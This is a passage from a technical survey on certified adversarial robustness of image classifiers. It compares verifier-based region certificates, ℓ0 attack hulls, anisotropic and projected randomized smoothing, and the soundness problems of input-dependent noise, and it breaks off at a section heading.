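The verifier computes a linear lower bound on the margin in favour of the wrong label. If the bound is positive throughout the box, the program stops. Otherwise, it looks for a smaller box on which the same linear function has a minimum closer to zero. For example, if the minimum is −10, the next box might have to raise it to −9.9. Requiring the minimum to reach zero in one step would often shrink the box more than necessary, because the verifier's bounds tighten as the box shrinks.

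For changes to pixel brightness, each step maximises the total width of the intervals. This is a linear program, because the objective and the constraint are both linear in the intervals' endpoints. As in the linear examples, the solution can allow a few pixels only a single value each while leaving the rest with wide intervals.

The optional polytope step starts again from the large box around the attacks. The program turns the verifier's linear bounds for that box into cuts. It then moves each cut outward until the cut removes none of the smaller, certified box, so the resulting polytope always contains the certified box.

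Cuts for the rival classes alone made slow progress, so Dimitrov and colleagues also add two cuts for every ReLU whose input can change sign inside the region, which reduces the error from those ReLUs. The program repeats this until the verifier certifies the whole polytope.

This verification takes a lot of computation because, without the sign rule, the program has to solve two linear programs per neuron, one for the lower bound and one for the upper. It can skip neurons that could not change sign even in the large starting box. If it skipped none, a network with eight layers of 200 ReLUs would need 3,200 linear programs in every round.

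Dimitrov and colleagues measure a region's size by the number of distinct images it contains. For polytopes, they count the images in the smallest surrounding box, which gives only an upper limit on that number. The table lists medians and includes a baseline that shrinks the starting box by the same amount on every side.

| Network | Uniform shrinking | PARADE box | Upper limit for polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
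| MNIST, 8×200 | 10^24 | 10^121 | 10^191 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 10^339 | 10^494 | 10^561 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 10^9 | 10^137 | 10^173 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 10^360 | 10^486 | 10^543 |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 10^380 | 10^573 | 10^654 |

PARADE failed to produce a box containing more than 1,000 images for one of the 194 starting regions, and the baseline failed for 53. Each box on the large CIFAR-10 network took about two minutes. On one of the MNIST networks, a box took 74 seconds on average and a polytope took 141 seconds. Uniform shrinking took between 171 and 1,933 seconds on the MNIST networks.

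The advantage of polytopes over boxes is uncertain, because a polytope can fill very little of the box around it. Even if the upper limits were exact, the gain would be only a factor of 1.04 to 1.23 per feature. These factors are the limits divided by the box counts, taken to the 784th or 3,072nd root to match the number of features.

Dimitrov and colleagues also compared PARADE with the volume-maximising box search that Liu, Tomioka and Cevher published in 2019. Both programs started from the same boxes and took about 200 seconds each. PARADE certified all 84 regions, with a median size of 10^184, and the older method certified 76, with a median of 10^46. The medians differ by a factor of about 1.5 per pixel.

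Maximising total width gave the larger size when size was measured by counting images. Counting favours this objective more than volume does, because a pixel fixed at one value multiplies the count by 1 but makes the volume zero. The programs also use different verifiers and search steps, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the objective.

For rotations, scaling and similar changes, PARADE searches for a box of three or four transformation parameters and maximises its log volume. Dimitrov and colleagues omit the polytope step here because it requires a verifier whose only errors come from activation functions. On the small CIFAR-10 network, regions that combined rotation, scaling and shearing took about 23 minutes each. The median number of images per region was somewhere between 10^599 and 10^1173, so a pixel-based count is only a loose measure of regions with this shape.

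The same experiments show that a high success rate among samples does not prove that a whole region is adversarial. An existing sampling method found 24 regions of transformations in which, on average, 95.5% of samples were adversarial. In each region, the researchers then examined a box in the corner nearest the original image, with edges a tenth as long as the region's. In 14 of the 24 regions, fewer than half the samples from this corner were adversarial, and in nine of those none were. With three parameters, the corner makes up a thousandth of the region's volume, so samples from the whole region would rarely fall in it.

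### Attacks that change only a few pixels

Sometimes the attack determines the shape. An attacker who can change any t pixels to any permitted values can choose any input in an ℓ0 ball of radius t, since the ℓ0 distance counts the features that differ. For three features with ranges from −1 to 1, an input at zero and t = 2, the ball consists of three squares that cross at the input, so it has no volume, however serious the attack.

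If the attacker can choose which pixels to change, the smallest box around an ℓ0 ball contains every image. No useful classifier gives all images the same label, so a verifier that works on this box always fails.

A tighter region is the convex hull, which is the smallest convex one. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen prove that it is the surrounding box intersected with an ℓ1-like polytope. An image is in this polytope if its pixels' fractions sum to at most t, where a pixel's fraction is the size of its change divided by the distance from its original value to the end of the range in the direction of the change. If a pixel starts at 0.7 in a range from −1 to 1 and moves to 0.3, its fraction is 0.4/1.7, or 0.235.

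In the three-feature example, the hull is the cube with its eight corners cut off and has a volume of 6.67. The ℓ1-like polytope alone has a volume of 10.67, because its tips reach ±2 while the features can only take values within ±1.

A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull, so linear bound propagation can handle the ℓ0 ball exactly at the input. The program computes the most that changing each pixel could lower the function, then adds the t largest reductions. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen illustrate this with 2y1 − 3y2 + 7y3, which equals 3.95 at the input (−0.3, 0, 0.65). Changing y1, y2 and y3 can lower it by at most 1.4, 3 and 11.55 respectively.

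| Region, with t = 2 | Reduction | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Surrounding box | 1.4 + 3 + 11.55 | −12 |
| ℓ0 ball or its convex hull | 3 + 11.55 | −10.6 |
| ℓ1-like polytope alone | 2 × 11.55 | −19.15 |

The polytope's bound comes from a tip where y3 is −2.65, far outside the permitted range. With 20 pixels and t = 2, the polytope has only 0.002% more volume than the hull, but their bounds differ so much because the polytope still has tips, and a linear function can have its minimum at one. In the experiments, even the surrounding box verified more cases than the polytope did for t above 4.

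The exact rule is often too weak on its own because errors still build up in later layers. With a single changed pixel, it verified 94 of 97 robust images on one fully connected MNIST network. It verified none on the large convolutional MNIST network or on any of the Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks tested.

It works better inside CoVerD, a complete verifier for ℓ0 attacks that splits the problem into smaller sets of pixels. A 784-pixel image has about 15.6 billion combinations of four pixels, and a set of 200 pixels contains about 65 million of them, all of which are covered by one successful proof for the set. The original CoVerD lets every pixel in a set change at once, whereas the new version lets only t of them change, so proofs succeed for larger sets.

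On CoVerD's hardest benchmarks, the new version was between 1.24 and 7.07 times as fast as the old one, with a geometric mean of 3.16. It was sometimes slower, but only on problems that both versions finished within minutes. Here a more precise shape saves time overall because it requires fewer calls to the verifier.

### Collecting many balls

If two regions are certified for the same label, so is their union. Merging two boxes into one is harder, because the program must also certify the extra inputs in the smallest box around both.

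Chehade and colleagues build unions of certified balls with a program called LEVIS-β. After certifying a ball, the program searches in a chosen direction for the next violating input. It then moves to a point just inside the ball's surface, adjusts the point if another ball already covers it, and computes a new ball there. It can also restart from sampled points, so the union need not be connected. Each ball has its own proof of the same property.

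On the power-flow problem, LEVIS-β found 52 balls with radii from 0.10 to 23.58 (median 0.42). Together, the smallest three quarters of the balls have at most 1.5% of the largest ball's volume. Most of the computation therefore goes into finding small balls near the boundary, which help trace the boundary's shape but add little volume.

A related program, LEVIS-α, keeps a single ball and moves its centre. It finds violating inputs on opposite sides, moves the centre to their average and repeats. On the power-flow problem, the final radius was three to nine times as large as those of the baselines, which included the largest ball around the original input. The convergence proof covers only convex safe regions, and Chehade and colleagues acknowledge that the process can oscillate in others. The final ball may not contain the original input, in which case it gives no information about that input's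 robustness.

Finding each ball exactly requires solving a mixed-integer program. To save time, Chehade and colleagues first solve a version without integer variables, then add them back only for ReLUs whose state remains unclear. On networks with 894 neurons, this reduced the time per ball from 10.48 to 1.34 seconds for MNIST and from 17.47 to 5.96 seconds for CIFAR-10.

The faster method is guaranteed to find the nearest violating input only if the other ReLUs are in the right state. If it finds a more distant one, the radius is too large and the ball may contain a violation. Most of the MNIST radii were below 0.07, and the reported error was at most 0.004, which is small for an estimate but enough to invalidate a certificate.

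Balls can also be joined when their labels are not specified in advance. Two overlapping certified balls must have the same label, because an input in both cannot have two labels. *Double Bubble, Toil and Trouble* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2022) uses this to enlarge the certified radius around an input. For example, if the input has a certified ball of radius 1 and a point 0.5 away has one of radius 1.7, the second ball contains the first. The second ball's nearest edge is 1.2 from the input, so the input's certified radius rises to 1.2.

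Cullen and colleagues apply the method to randomized smoothing with Gaussian noise, where a single larger ball cannot improve the input's certified radius if the class probabilities are exact. The inequality behind the smoothing certificate implies that moving the centre can increase the radius by at most the distance moved. If the input's radius is 1, a point 0.5 away can have a radius of at most 1.5, so its ball certifies a radius of at most 1 around the input. However, the program estimates the probabilities from random samples, and the estimates can break this limit. Some of the gain from single larger balls may therefore be sampling error, particularly because the search selects points with favourable estimates.

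Two balls together can still increase the certified radius around an input. Suppose the input has a certified radius of 1, and two points 0.5 away on opposite sides each have a radius of 1.2. Either of these two balls alone guarantees only 0.7 around the input, but each covers the side where the other falls short. The nearest uncovered points are on the ring where the two surfaces meet, at a distance of √(1.2² − 0.5²), or about 1.09, from the input.

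One more ball cannot improve this by itself, because it would have to cover the entire ring. The number of balls needed to cover the ring grows exponentially with the number of features, so Cullen and colleagues stop at three, including the input's own ball. They also use the limits on pixel values, because the nearest edge of an off-centre ball may lie outside the set of possible images. Altogether, they improved the certified radius for more than 80% of inputs from Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, by 5% on average.

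### The price of a richer shape

Unions are flexible but can need millions of pieces to describe a simple set. For a linear classifier with 20 nonzero weights, the stretched ℓ1 ball has about 43 million times the volume of the largest box inside it. Filling the ball would therefore take at least 43 million boxes, although 20 weights and a margin are enough to describe it.

The table gives approximate costs for an image with 784 pixels. It leaves out the input itself, which a centred shape also needs.

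| Certified region | Numbers to store | Test for one new input | Main cost of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 1 | Largest change | Search for one radius |
| ℓ1 or ℓ2 ball | 1 | Sum of changes, or of their squares | Search for one radius |
| General box | 1,568 | Two comparisons per pixel | Search over 1,568 ends |
| Cube with nine cuts | 7,066 | Cube test and nine weighted sums | One bound calculation |
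| ℓ0 ball | 1 | Number of changed pixels | Proofs for many sets of pixels |
| Union of 52 cubes | 40,820 | Up to 52 cube tests | 52 searches |

Cuts take little computation when they come directly from one bound calculation, as in the method of Liu, Salzmann and Süsstrunk. They take a lot when a program such as PARADE verifies the new polytope again to improve it. PARADE's polytopes can also have thousands of cuts, and each cut takes 785 numbers to store.

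Testing a single input is easy for every shape in the table, but an engineer may need to know whether a certificate covers a whole box of sensor errors. If the certified region is a box, the engineer can compare the ends of the intervals. If it is a polytope, the engineer can apply the sign rule to each cut. A union can be hard to check, because several regions may cover the error box together when none covers it alone. Deciding whether a union of boxes covers a given box is coNP-hard, because it includes the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of alternatives is always true, with each alternative corresponding to one box.

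A polytope is also harder to read than a box, because the tolerance for one feature can depend on the values of the others. In the cut cube of the running example, feature 1 can rise by 1 if feature 2 does not rise, but only by 0.75 if feature 2 rises by 1. An engineer who wants one fixed tolerance per feature has to pick a box inside the polytope, and so must again choose between volume and minimum width.

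## Region shape in randomized smoothing

Verifiers analyze a network's weights, which limits them to fairly small networks. Randomized smoothing uses only the network's outputs, so it also works on large image classifiers. The shape of the random noise determines the shape of the certified region.

### From vote share to radius

The method starts from any classifier, called the base classifier. To label an input x, it adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature, runs the base classifier on the noisy input, and repeats this many times. The smoothed classifier outputs the most frequent label. The certificate covers the smoothed classifier, not the base classifier.

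Suppose there are two classes and class A wins a share p of the votes. An attacker then moves the input by a distance r. The certificate uses no information about the base classifier except p, so it has to hold for the worst base classifier with that vote share. The worst one has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. Let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A vote share of p puts the flat boundary at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Moving towards it by r lowers the share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which reaches one half when

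r = σΦ⁻¹(p)

This is the certified ℓ2 radius. With more than two classes, the radius is σ/2 times the difference between Φ⁻¹ of the winning class's share and Φ⁻¹ of the runner-up's. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this in 2019, and *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) starts from their result.

In practice, the vote share has to be estimated. Eiras and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and 100,000 more to compute a lower bound on its share, with a failure probability of 0.1%. The certificate is therefore a statistical guarantee, unlike a verifier's proof. Even if all 100,000 votes are for that class, the lower bound is only 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ.

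More noise raises the cap on the certified radius but makes the images harder to classify. Súkeník and colleagues conclude that inputs near a decision boundary need less noise than inputs far from it. The appropriate amount of noise also differs between features, because noise in an unimportant pixel takes fewer votes from the predicted class than noise in an important one.

### Unequal noise gives an ellipsoid

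Let feature i have its own noise scale σ_i. Dividing every feature by its σ_i turns the noise into ordinary noise with standard deviation 1, and in the rescaled space the certified region is a ball of radius Φ⁻¹(p). Undoing the rescaling stretches the ball into an ellipsoid:

sum of (δ_i/σ_i)² < Φ⁻¹(p)²

The certified ellipsoid's semi-axis along feature i is σ_iΦ⁻¹(p), where σ_i is the standard deviation of the noise in that feature and p is the vote share. For a vote share of 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28. Noise of 0.25 in feature 1 and 1 in feature 2 gives semi-axes of 0.32 and 1.28, while noise of 0.5 in both gives a disc of radius 0.64. Both regions have an area of 1.29 because their noise scales have the same product. With that product and the vote share fixed, unequal noise changes only the shape. Unequal noise increases the volume when the larger noise is in features the classifier is insensitive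 to, because it lowers the vote share less there.

The running example, which keeps its label while 4δ1 + δ2 ≤ 4, shows how large that gain can be. The noise changes 4δ1 + δ2 by a random amount with standard deviation √(16σ1² + σ2²), and this standard deviation determines the vote share.

| Noise in features 1 and 2 | Vote share | Semi-axes | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 97.4% | 0.97 and 0.97 | 2.96 |
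| 0.25 and 1 | 99.8% | 0.71 and 2.83 | 6.28 |
| 1 and 0.25 | 84.1% | 1.00 and 0.25 | 0.78 |

The regions in the first two rows are the largest disc and the largest axis-aligned ellipse, centred on the input, that any method could certify for this classifier. Smoothing loses nothing here because it does not move a flat decision boundary. In the last row, the noise is in the wrong feature, and the region has about a quarter of the disc's area.

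The shape of the certified region depends on the noise distribution. If the noise on each feature i is uniform between −λ_i and λ_i, the region is a stretched ℓ1 ball whose half-axis along feature i is λ_i times the difference between the top two vote shares. For example, with two classes and a top vote share of 0.9, the difference is 0.8 and the half-axis is 0.8λ_i.

Smoothing is poorly suited to certifying boxes. The largest box inside an ellipsoid has half-widths equal to the semi-axes divided by √d, where d is the number of features. For a 784-pixel image, a radius of 0.64 therefore guarantees a cube with a half-width of only 0.023. Choosing different noise helps little. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) reports that, in tests, a broader family of noise distributions improved on Gaussian noise by at most a constant factor for ℓp distances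 with p above 2, which approach the ℓ∞ distance as p grows.

### ANCER's noise for each input

ANCER, the method of Eiras and colleagues, searches for the best noise scales for each input separately. It maximises the geometric mean of the ellipsoid's semi-axes, and so its volume, subject to a lower bound on its minimum width. The shortest semi-axis must be at least as long as the radius of the best ball found with equal noise in every direction. An ellipsoid that meets this constraint contains the ball, so it is a superior certificate by their superset criterion.

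The program solves a relaxed version. It starts from the equal noise level that an earlier method chose for the same input and keeps every σ_i at or above that level. It also adds the shortest semi-axis to the objective, then takes 100 gradient steps, each using 100 noisy copies of the input. Extra noise can still lower the vote share, so the final ellipsoid may not contain the ball.

The table gives average sizes on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, counting misclassified images as zero. The networks were trained by three methods. The first uses noisy images, SmoothAdv also uses adversarial examples, and MACER rewards a large certified radius.

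| Dataset and training | Fixed equal noise: radius | Equal noise per input: radius | ANCER: shortest semi-axis | ANCER: geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noisy images | 0.72 | 1.12 | 1.45 | 1.77 |
| CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv | 0.83 | 1.01 | 1.22 | 1.57 |
| CIFAR-10, MACER | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.14 | 1.48 |
| ImageNet, noisy images | 1.10 | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.98 |
| ImageNet, SmoothAdv | 1.29 | 1.43 | 1.81 | 1.97 |

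The longer shortest semi-axis is possible because changing the noise changes the smoothed classifier, so each column describes a different classifier. For a fixed classifier, the shortest semi-axis of a certified ellipsoid cannot be longer than the radius of the largest certified ball.

Eiras and colleagues checked whether ANCER had only benefited from more optimisation. They gave the equal-noise method 100 extra steps, and its noise scale ended up close to ANCER's smallest one. But ANCER's vote shares were much better, which they attribute to noise that fits the decision boundary.

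Averages can obscure the images on which ANCER certifies a smaller ball than rival methods. The ball inside its ellipsoid was at least as large as theirs for 94% of ImageNet images with the network trained on noisy images, but for only 50% of CIFAR-10 images with the MACER network. With uniform noise on ImageNet, nearly all the gain was in volume. The average ℓ1 radius rose only from 0.729 to 0.730, while the geometric mean of the half-axes rose to 1.513.

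The ellipsoids are moderately stretched. In a test on CIFAR-10, the largest noise scale was at most about five times the smallest, and the larger scales tended to fall on background pixels. The search increased the time per image from 1.6 to 2.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 110 to 147 seconds on ImageNet.

### A neighbour with different noise

Choosing the noise distribution separately for each input breaks the certificate. The proof compares votes at x with votes at a neighbour under the same distribution, so it doesn't apply if the program chooses a different one for the neighbour.

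An example with one feature shows the failure. Suppose the base classifier outputs A between −1 and 1 and B everywhere else. At input 0, noise of 0.5 gives A 95.4% of the votes and a certified radius of 0.845. The input 0.5 is well within that radius, and with the same noise A still gets 84% of the votes there. If the program instead uses noise of 2 for this input, most noisy copies land outside the interval, A's share drops to 37%, and the smoothed classifier outputs B inside a region certified as A.

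Súkeník and colleagues proved that in high dimensions even small differences in noise scale are harmful, at least for a certificate based only on vote shares. When the two noise scales differ, the worst base classifier has a spherical boundary instead of a flat one, and the sphere separates the two noises by their length.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 features, so Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5 per feature has a length of about 27.7, give or take about 0.35. Reducing the noise by 4.7% lowers the typical length to 26.4. A base classifier could return A for noise longer than 26.6 and B for shorter noise. A would then win 99.9% of the votes with the original noise and about a quarter with the reduced noise, although the input is the same.

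The theorem gives limits for any pair of inputs. If the first input has a vote share of 0.999 and the second's noise scale is below the listed fraction of the first's, no certificate of this kind can cover the second input, however close the two are.

| Dataset | Smallest usable fraction |
|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.953 |
| ImageNet | 0.994 |

These limits are necessary but not sufficient, because a neighbour some distance away needs noise that matches even more closely. They also assume equal noise in all features, but varying the noise between features while keeping the volume constant would not avoid the problem. If the neighbour's noise on CIFAR-10 were 5% larger in half the features and 5% smaller in the rest, a suitable base classifier could distinguish the two noises just as well.

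A trained network is unlikely to behave like this worst case, but the certificate cannot rule it out because it depends only on the votes.

Súkeník and colleagues propose a repair in which the noise scale changes very slowly across the input space. They limit how fast its logarithm can change with distance, then certify the largest radius within which the proof covers every neighbour. The resulting certificates are sound, but the noise can adapt only a little to each input. In a comparison that Hong and colleagues compiled for CIFAR-10, this method certified 62% of images at radius 0.25 and 18% at radius 1, against 61% and 22% for ordinary smoothing.

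### Remembering earlier regions

ANCER keeps freely chosen noise and adds a memory, which it adapts from earlier work on equal noise. The program stores every input it has certified, with its label and region. It compares each new input with all the stored entries that have a different label:

- If the new input lies inside one of those regions, the program abstains.
- If only the two regions overlap, it shrinks the new one until they no longer touch.
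- It then stores the new input with its label and region.

In the one-feature example, input 0.5 arrives after input 0, falls inside the region certified as A, and gets no answer. This removes the contradiction, but the guarantee is weaker than an ordinary certificate. A later input in the region cannot receive a different label, but it can still be refused an answer, so an attacker who wants a refusal may succeed.

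The results also depend on the order of queries. If 0.5 is queried first, noise of 2 gives it the label B and a certified region from about −0.15 to 1.15. Input 0 then falls inside that region and gets no answer. An attacker who can submit inputs early could use this to prevent later legitimate inputs from getting answers.

When ANCER shrinks a new region to avoid an old one, the new region can lose the shape that ANCER found for it. Computing the largest ellipsoid that avoids another ellipsoid is hard, so ANCER replaces the new region with a ball. The ball's radius is the smaller of the distance to the old region and the new ellipsoid's shortest semi-axis.

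Query time is proportional to the number of stored entries, and each CIFAR-10 entry needs 6,144 numbers for its centre and noise scales. Eiras and colleagues suggest search trees to speed up queries and recommend ANCER for offline use, where response time matters less.

They found very few overlaps in their tests and report worst-case results in which the classifier abstains whenever two regions intersect. But test images are far apart, so these tests rarely require the memory to handle an overlap. An attacker who sends many close variants of one image would require it to do so much more often.

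Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, object that the memory changes the classifier after every input, which makes it unclear which classifier the certificate describes. Even if the certificate describes the whole system, including its history, two copies with different histories can classify the same input differently.

### Freezing the noise at the clean input

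Hong and Hong (2022), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing*, derived the unequal-noise certificate by another route and reported it as a ball. Its radius depends only on the smallest noise scale:

R = (smallest σ_i) × Φ⁻¹(p)

With noise standard deviations of 0.25 and 1 and a share p of 0.9, the radius is 0.32. The disc has a quarter of the ellipse's area, so reporting only the radius leaves out three quarters of the certified area. More noise in the other features does not change the radius formula, but it can change p.

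In a 2025 follow-up, Hong and colleagues report the radius alongside the geometric mean of the semi-axes. Their proof rescales the features, as in the derivation above, which extends any existing smoothing certificate to unequal noise. They claim tighter certificates than ANCER's, but the two sets of formulas are the same for Gaussian and uniform noise. Hong and Hong had already written in 2022 that their theoretical results matched ANCER's.

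In both papers, a small trained network, the noise generator, takes the input and outputs a scale and a mean offset for each pixel. The mean offset shifts every noisy copy in the same direction. If the offset is the same for all inputs, the proof still holds, and the offset can raise the vote share by moving inputs away from a decision boundary.

The 2022 paper reports that the radius at which its method still certified 20% of images rose from 1.10 to 2.96 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.92 to 3.73 on ImageNet. The 2025 paper reports certifying 65% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 2.25, where the best earlier result in its comparison was 23%. That comparison understates ANCER's performance. At radius 1, it lists the 34% that ANCER achieved with the MACER network, but ANCER reached 53% with the network trained on noisy images.

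A more serious problem is that these figures describe a different classifier from the one used for prediction. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that input-dependent noise can make certificates unsound, so during certification they generate the noise from the clean input and keep it fixed for every perturbed version. The theorem then holds for a classifier with fixed noise. Their prediction algorithm, however, generates noise from whatever input it receives, which under attack is the perturbed one. To use the fixed noise, the system would need the clean input, in which case it could classify that input directly.

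The proof does not exclude an extreme generator that recognises the class of an input and returns the mean offset that turns the input into a standard picture of that class. Every noisy copy is then a copy of the standard picture, so almost all the votes agree and the certified radius is close to the cap of 3.8σ. But the deployed system is only as robust as the generator, and a tiny change to the input might change which class the generator picks.

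There is no evidence that the trained generators work this way, although Hong and colleagues observe that theirs produces large mean offsets to compensate for strong noise. Hong and Hong also tested inputs that an attacker had altered before certification, and report that their method withstood these attacks better than ordinary smoothing. This is useful evidence about the attacks they tested, but the figures for input-dependent noise should not count as certified robustness of the deployed classifier.

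### One noise shape for all inputs

The simplest sound solution is to choose unequal noise once and use it for every input. It needs no memory, and the order of queries has no effect.

Hong and colleagues test two versions. In one, they set the noise variance by hand so that it grows with the square of the distance from the centre of the image, because the object is usually there. In the other, they train a network alongside the classifier to produce the noise scales. The network's input is constant, so it produces one set of scales for the whole dataset.

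The trained noise gave a modest gain in certified radius and a large one in geometric mean, which reached 6 on MNIST. The hand-made pattern improved the radius slightly at best and reduced it on CIFAR-10. These results fit the formula for the radius. Raising the noise in unimportant pixels enlarges the volume and loses few votes, but the radius grows only if the smallest noise scale or the vote share does.

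Eiras and colleagues are more pessimistic about shared noise. They averaged ANCER's optimised noise over CIFAR-10 inputs and applied the average to every image, using a SmoothAdv network trained with noise of 1.

| Noise | Accuracy at radius 0 | Average radius | Average geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed equal noise | 45% | 0.565 | 0.565 |
| ANCER, separate for each input | 44% | 0.871 | 0.992 |
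| Average of ANCER's noise | 29% | 0.329 | 0.379 |

The average did worse than plain equal noise by every measure. They take this as support for their view that decision boundaries differ too much between inputs for one shape to work. The test is weak, though, because nobody had optimised the average for shared use or trained the network on it. The dataset-wide noise of Hong and colleagues had both advantages and did better.

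### Projected smoothing

Per-pixel noise scales can stretch a region only along the feature axes. In the running example, the safest direction is diagonal. Raising feature 1 by 1 and lowering feature 2 by 4 leaves 4δ1 + δ2 unchanged, so unlimited noise in that direction would lose no votes. The certified region would become an infinite strip on which 4δ1 + δ2 lies between −4 and 4. If each feature's change is limited to between −4 and 4, the strip has an area of 16, compared with 6.28 for the largest ellipse aligned with the axes.

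Pfrommer and colleagues build regions of this kind for images. They compute the principal components of the training data, which are the directions in which the images vary most, and keep the first 450 of 3,072 for CIFAR-10 and the first 150 for SVHN. Their program reduces an image to these components, adds noise to them, turns each noisy version back into an image and classifies it.

Let U be the matrix whose columns are the retained directions. If the vote certifies a radius R among the components, the region in the original space is

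‖Uᵀδ‖ ≤ R

The certified region is a cylinder, round in the retained directions and unbounded in the discarded ones, because the projection removes any change in those directions before classification. The projection is the same for every input, so the certificate is sound without a memory of previously certified regions.

An unbounded region has infinite volume, so Pfrommer and colleagues count only the part inside the cube of possible images. They cannot compute that volume exactly, so they use a lower bound. The bound is the volume of the ball among the retained components multiplied by a guaranteed minimum size for the slice of the cube in the discarded directions. A larger ball makes the guaranteed slice smaller, so the bound is highest at a moderate radius. For CIFAR-10 that radius is never above 0.073, even if the vote certifies a much larger radius. The true volumes are probably far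 larger than those reported.

The table gives median volumes for correctly classified images, as fractions of the cube of possible images. All the methods use smoothing.

| Certified region | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 volume | SVHN accuracy | SVHN volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected smoothing | 85.8% | 10^−3175 | 91.4% | 10^−1578 |
| ANCER without memory | 87.4% | 10^−3881 | 91.2% | 10^−4031 |
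| ℓ2 ball | 87.8% | 10^−4377 | 92.6% | 10^−4280 |
| Cube | 85.4% | 10^−6102 | 92.6% | 10^−6171 |
| ℓ1 ball | 83.8% | 10^−9573 | 93.0% | 10^−9573 |

Leaving out the memory favours ANCER, since the memory would shrink its regions. Projected smoothing still beats it by a factor of 1.7 per feature on CIFAR-10 and 6.3 on SVHN. The cubes are tiny, since a volume of 10^−6102 means an edge of about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

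Some of the extra volume covers real attacks. Pfrommer and colleagues attacked an unprotected network using only directions that carry almost none of the variation in the images. Their attack succeeded about as often as an ordinary one but needed roughly four times as large a change per pixel. Projected smoothing is immune to such attacks if it discards those directions, but its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 2 percentage points lower than that of ordinary smoothing.

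The projection does little to increase the shortest distance to an attack. An attacker can still move the image within the retained directions, where the certified radii were similar to those of ordinary smoothing. A change to one pixel also lies partly in those directions. With 450 of 3,072 directions retained, a typical pixel can change alone by about 2.6 times as much as an ℓ2 ball of the same radius allows.

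Even that advantage can disappear for a cube if the projection retains the direction that changes every pixel's brightness equally, which points towards a corner of the cube. The largest certified cube then has a half-width of R/√d, the same as inside the ball. The principal components of photographs usually include a direction close to this one.

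## Certifying a region instead of a single input

A robustness certificate usually covers a region around one input. People who deploy a classifier also want a guarantee for unseen inputs, such as next month's sensor readings or users' future messages, so some researchers certify regions meant to contain many such inputs. "Robust" can then mean several things, and a proof of robustness in one sense may not establish it in another.

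### Three claims about a region

- Constant label: every input in the region R has label c.
- Robustness throughout R: every input in R keeps label c when each feature changes by at most ε.
- Global robustness: in a domain with several classes, any two inputs within ε of each other have the same label, unless the classifier flags one of them as uncertain.

A proof that the label is constant on R does not guarantee any tolerance for an input on the edge of R. For example, if a classifier keeps its label only while 4δ1 + δ2 ≤ 4, its largest-area certified box has half-widths 0.5 and 2. At the corner (0.5, 2), 4δ1 + δ2 already equals 4, so any increase in either feature changes the label.

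If an input is a distance t from the nearest face of the box, every feature can change by up to t without taking the input out of the box. But when there are many features, almost all of the box's volume lies close to some face. In a box with 784 features and edges of length 0.2, the points at least 0.01 from every face make up 0.9^784 of the volume, or about 10^−36.

Certifying a larger box proves robustness throughout a box R for one class. The cubes of radius ε around the points of R together fill R with every face moved outwards by ε. Every input in R is therefore robust to changes of up to ε exactly when the label is constant on the enlarged box. A complete verifier can check this in one call.

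In the example with ε = 0.1, the enlarged box has half-widths e1 + 0.1 and e2 + 0.1, so the original half-widths must satisfy 4e1 + e2 ≤ 3.5. The largest area falls from 4 to 3.06, with half-widths of 0.4375 and 1.75. For any linear classifier whose largest certified cube has radius r, the extra requirement shortens every edge of the volume-optimal box by a fraction ε/r, here one eighth. When ε reaches r, the box shrinks to the original input and the claim becomes the usual certificate for a single input.

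If the limit applies to the ℓ2 distance instead, the enlarged region is a box with rounded corners. Certifying the full enlarged box is sufficient but stricter than necessary. In the example, a change of ℓ2 length 0.1 uses at most 0.41 of the budget, while a change of 0.1 in each feature can use 0.5.

Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026) define the certified radius of a region in this way in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*. They edit small networks to remove one skill and preserve another, then prove the effect for every input in a box. Their enlarged boxes stop at the ends of the permitted range. They are nested, so bisection finds the largest ε. Finding it to within 0.001 would take at most 12 queries if ε could be anything up to 1. A solver timeout counts as a failure, so the reported radius may be too small.

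### Subsets, unions and the gaps between regions

Uddin and colleagues also state two elementary rules. A certificate for a region holds for every subset of it. If several regions have certificates for the same claim, their union has one too.

Both rules follow from the meaning of "every". The union rule requires that each region be certified for the same claim about the same classifier, and smoothing with input-dependent noise can break this condition. The rule also applies to robustness throughout a region. If the regions have different values of ε, the smallest one holds for the union.

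Neither rule covers the space between regions. Suppose a classifier with one feature outputs A below 1, B from 1 to 2, and A above 2. The intervals from 0 to 0.9 and from 2.1 to 3 are both certified as A, but their convex hull contains 1.5, where the label is B.

A linear classifier with two classes is an exception. Its score at a weighted average of inputs is the same weighted average of their scores, so every input on the line segment between two inputs with the same label also has that label. The convex hull of two certified boxes is therefore safe, but the smallest box containing them may not be, as the earlier example of boxes A and B showed.

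If a domain is globally robust, so is every subset of it, but the union of two globally robust domains may not be. Suppose inputs up to 1 have label A, inputs above 1 have label B, and ε is 0.1. The intervals from 0 to 1 and from 1.05 to 2 are each globally robust because each contains only one label. Their union is not, because 1 and 1.05 are within ε of each other and have different labels. Joining such certificates requires pieces that overlap by at least ε, so that every pair of inputs within ε of each other lies inside one piece.

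### Pairs of inputs and the decision boundary

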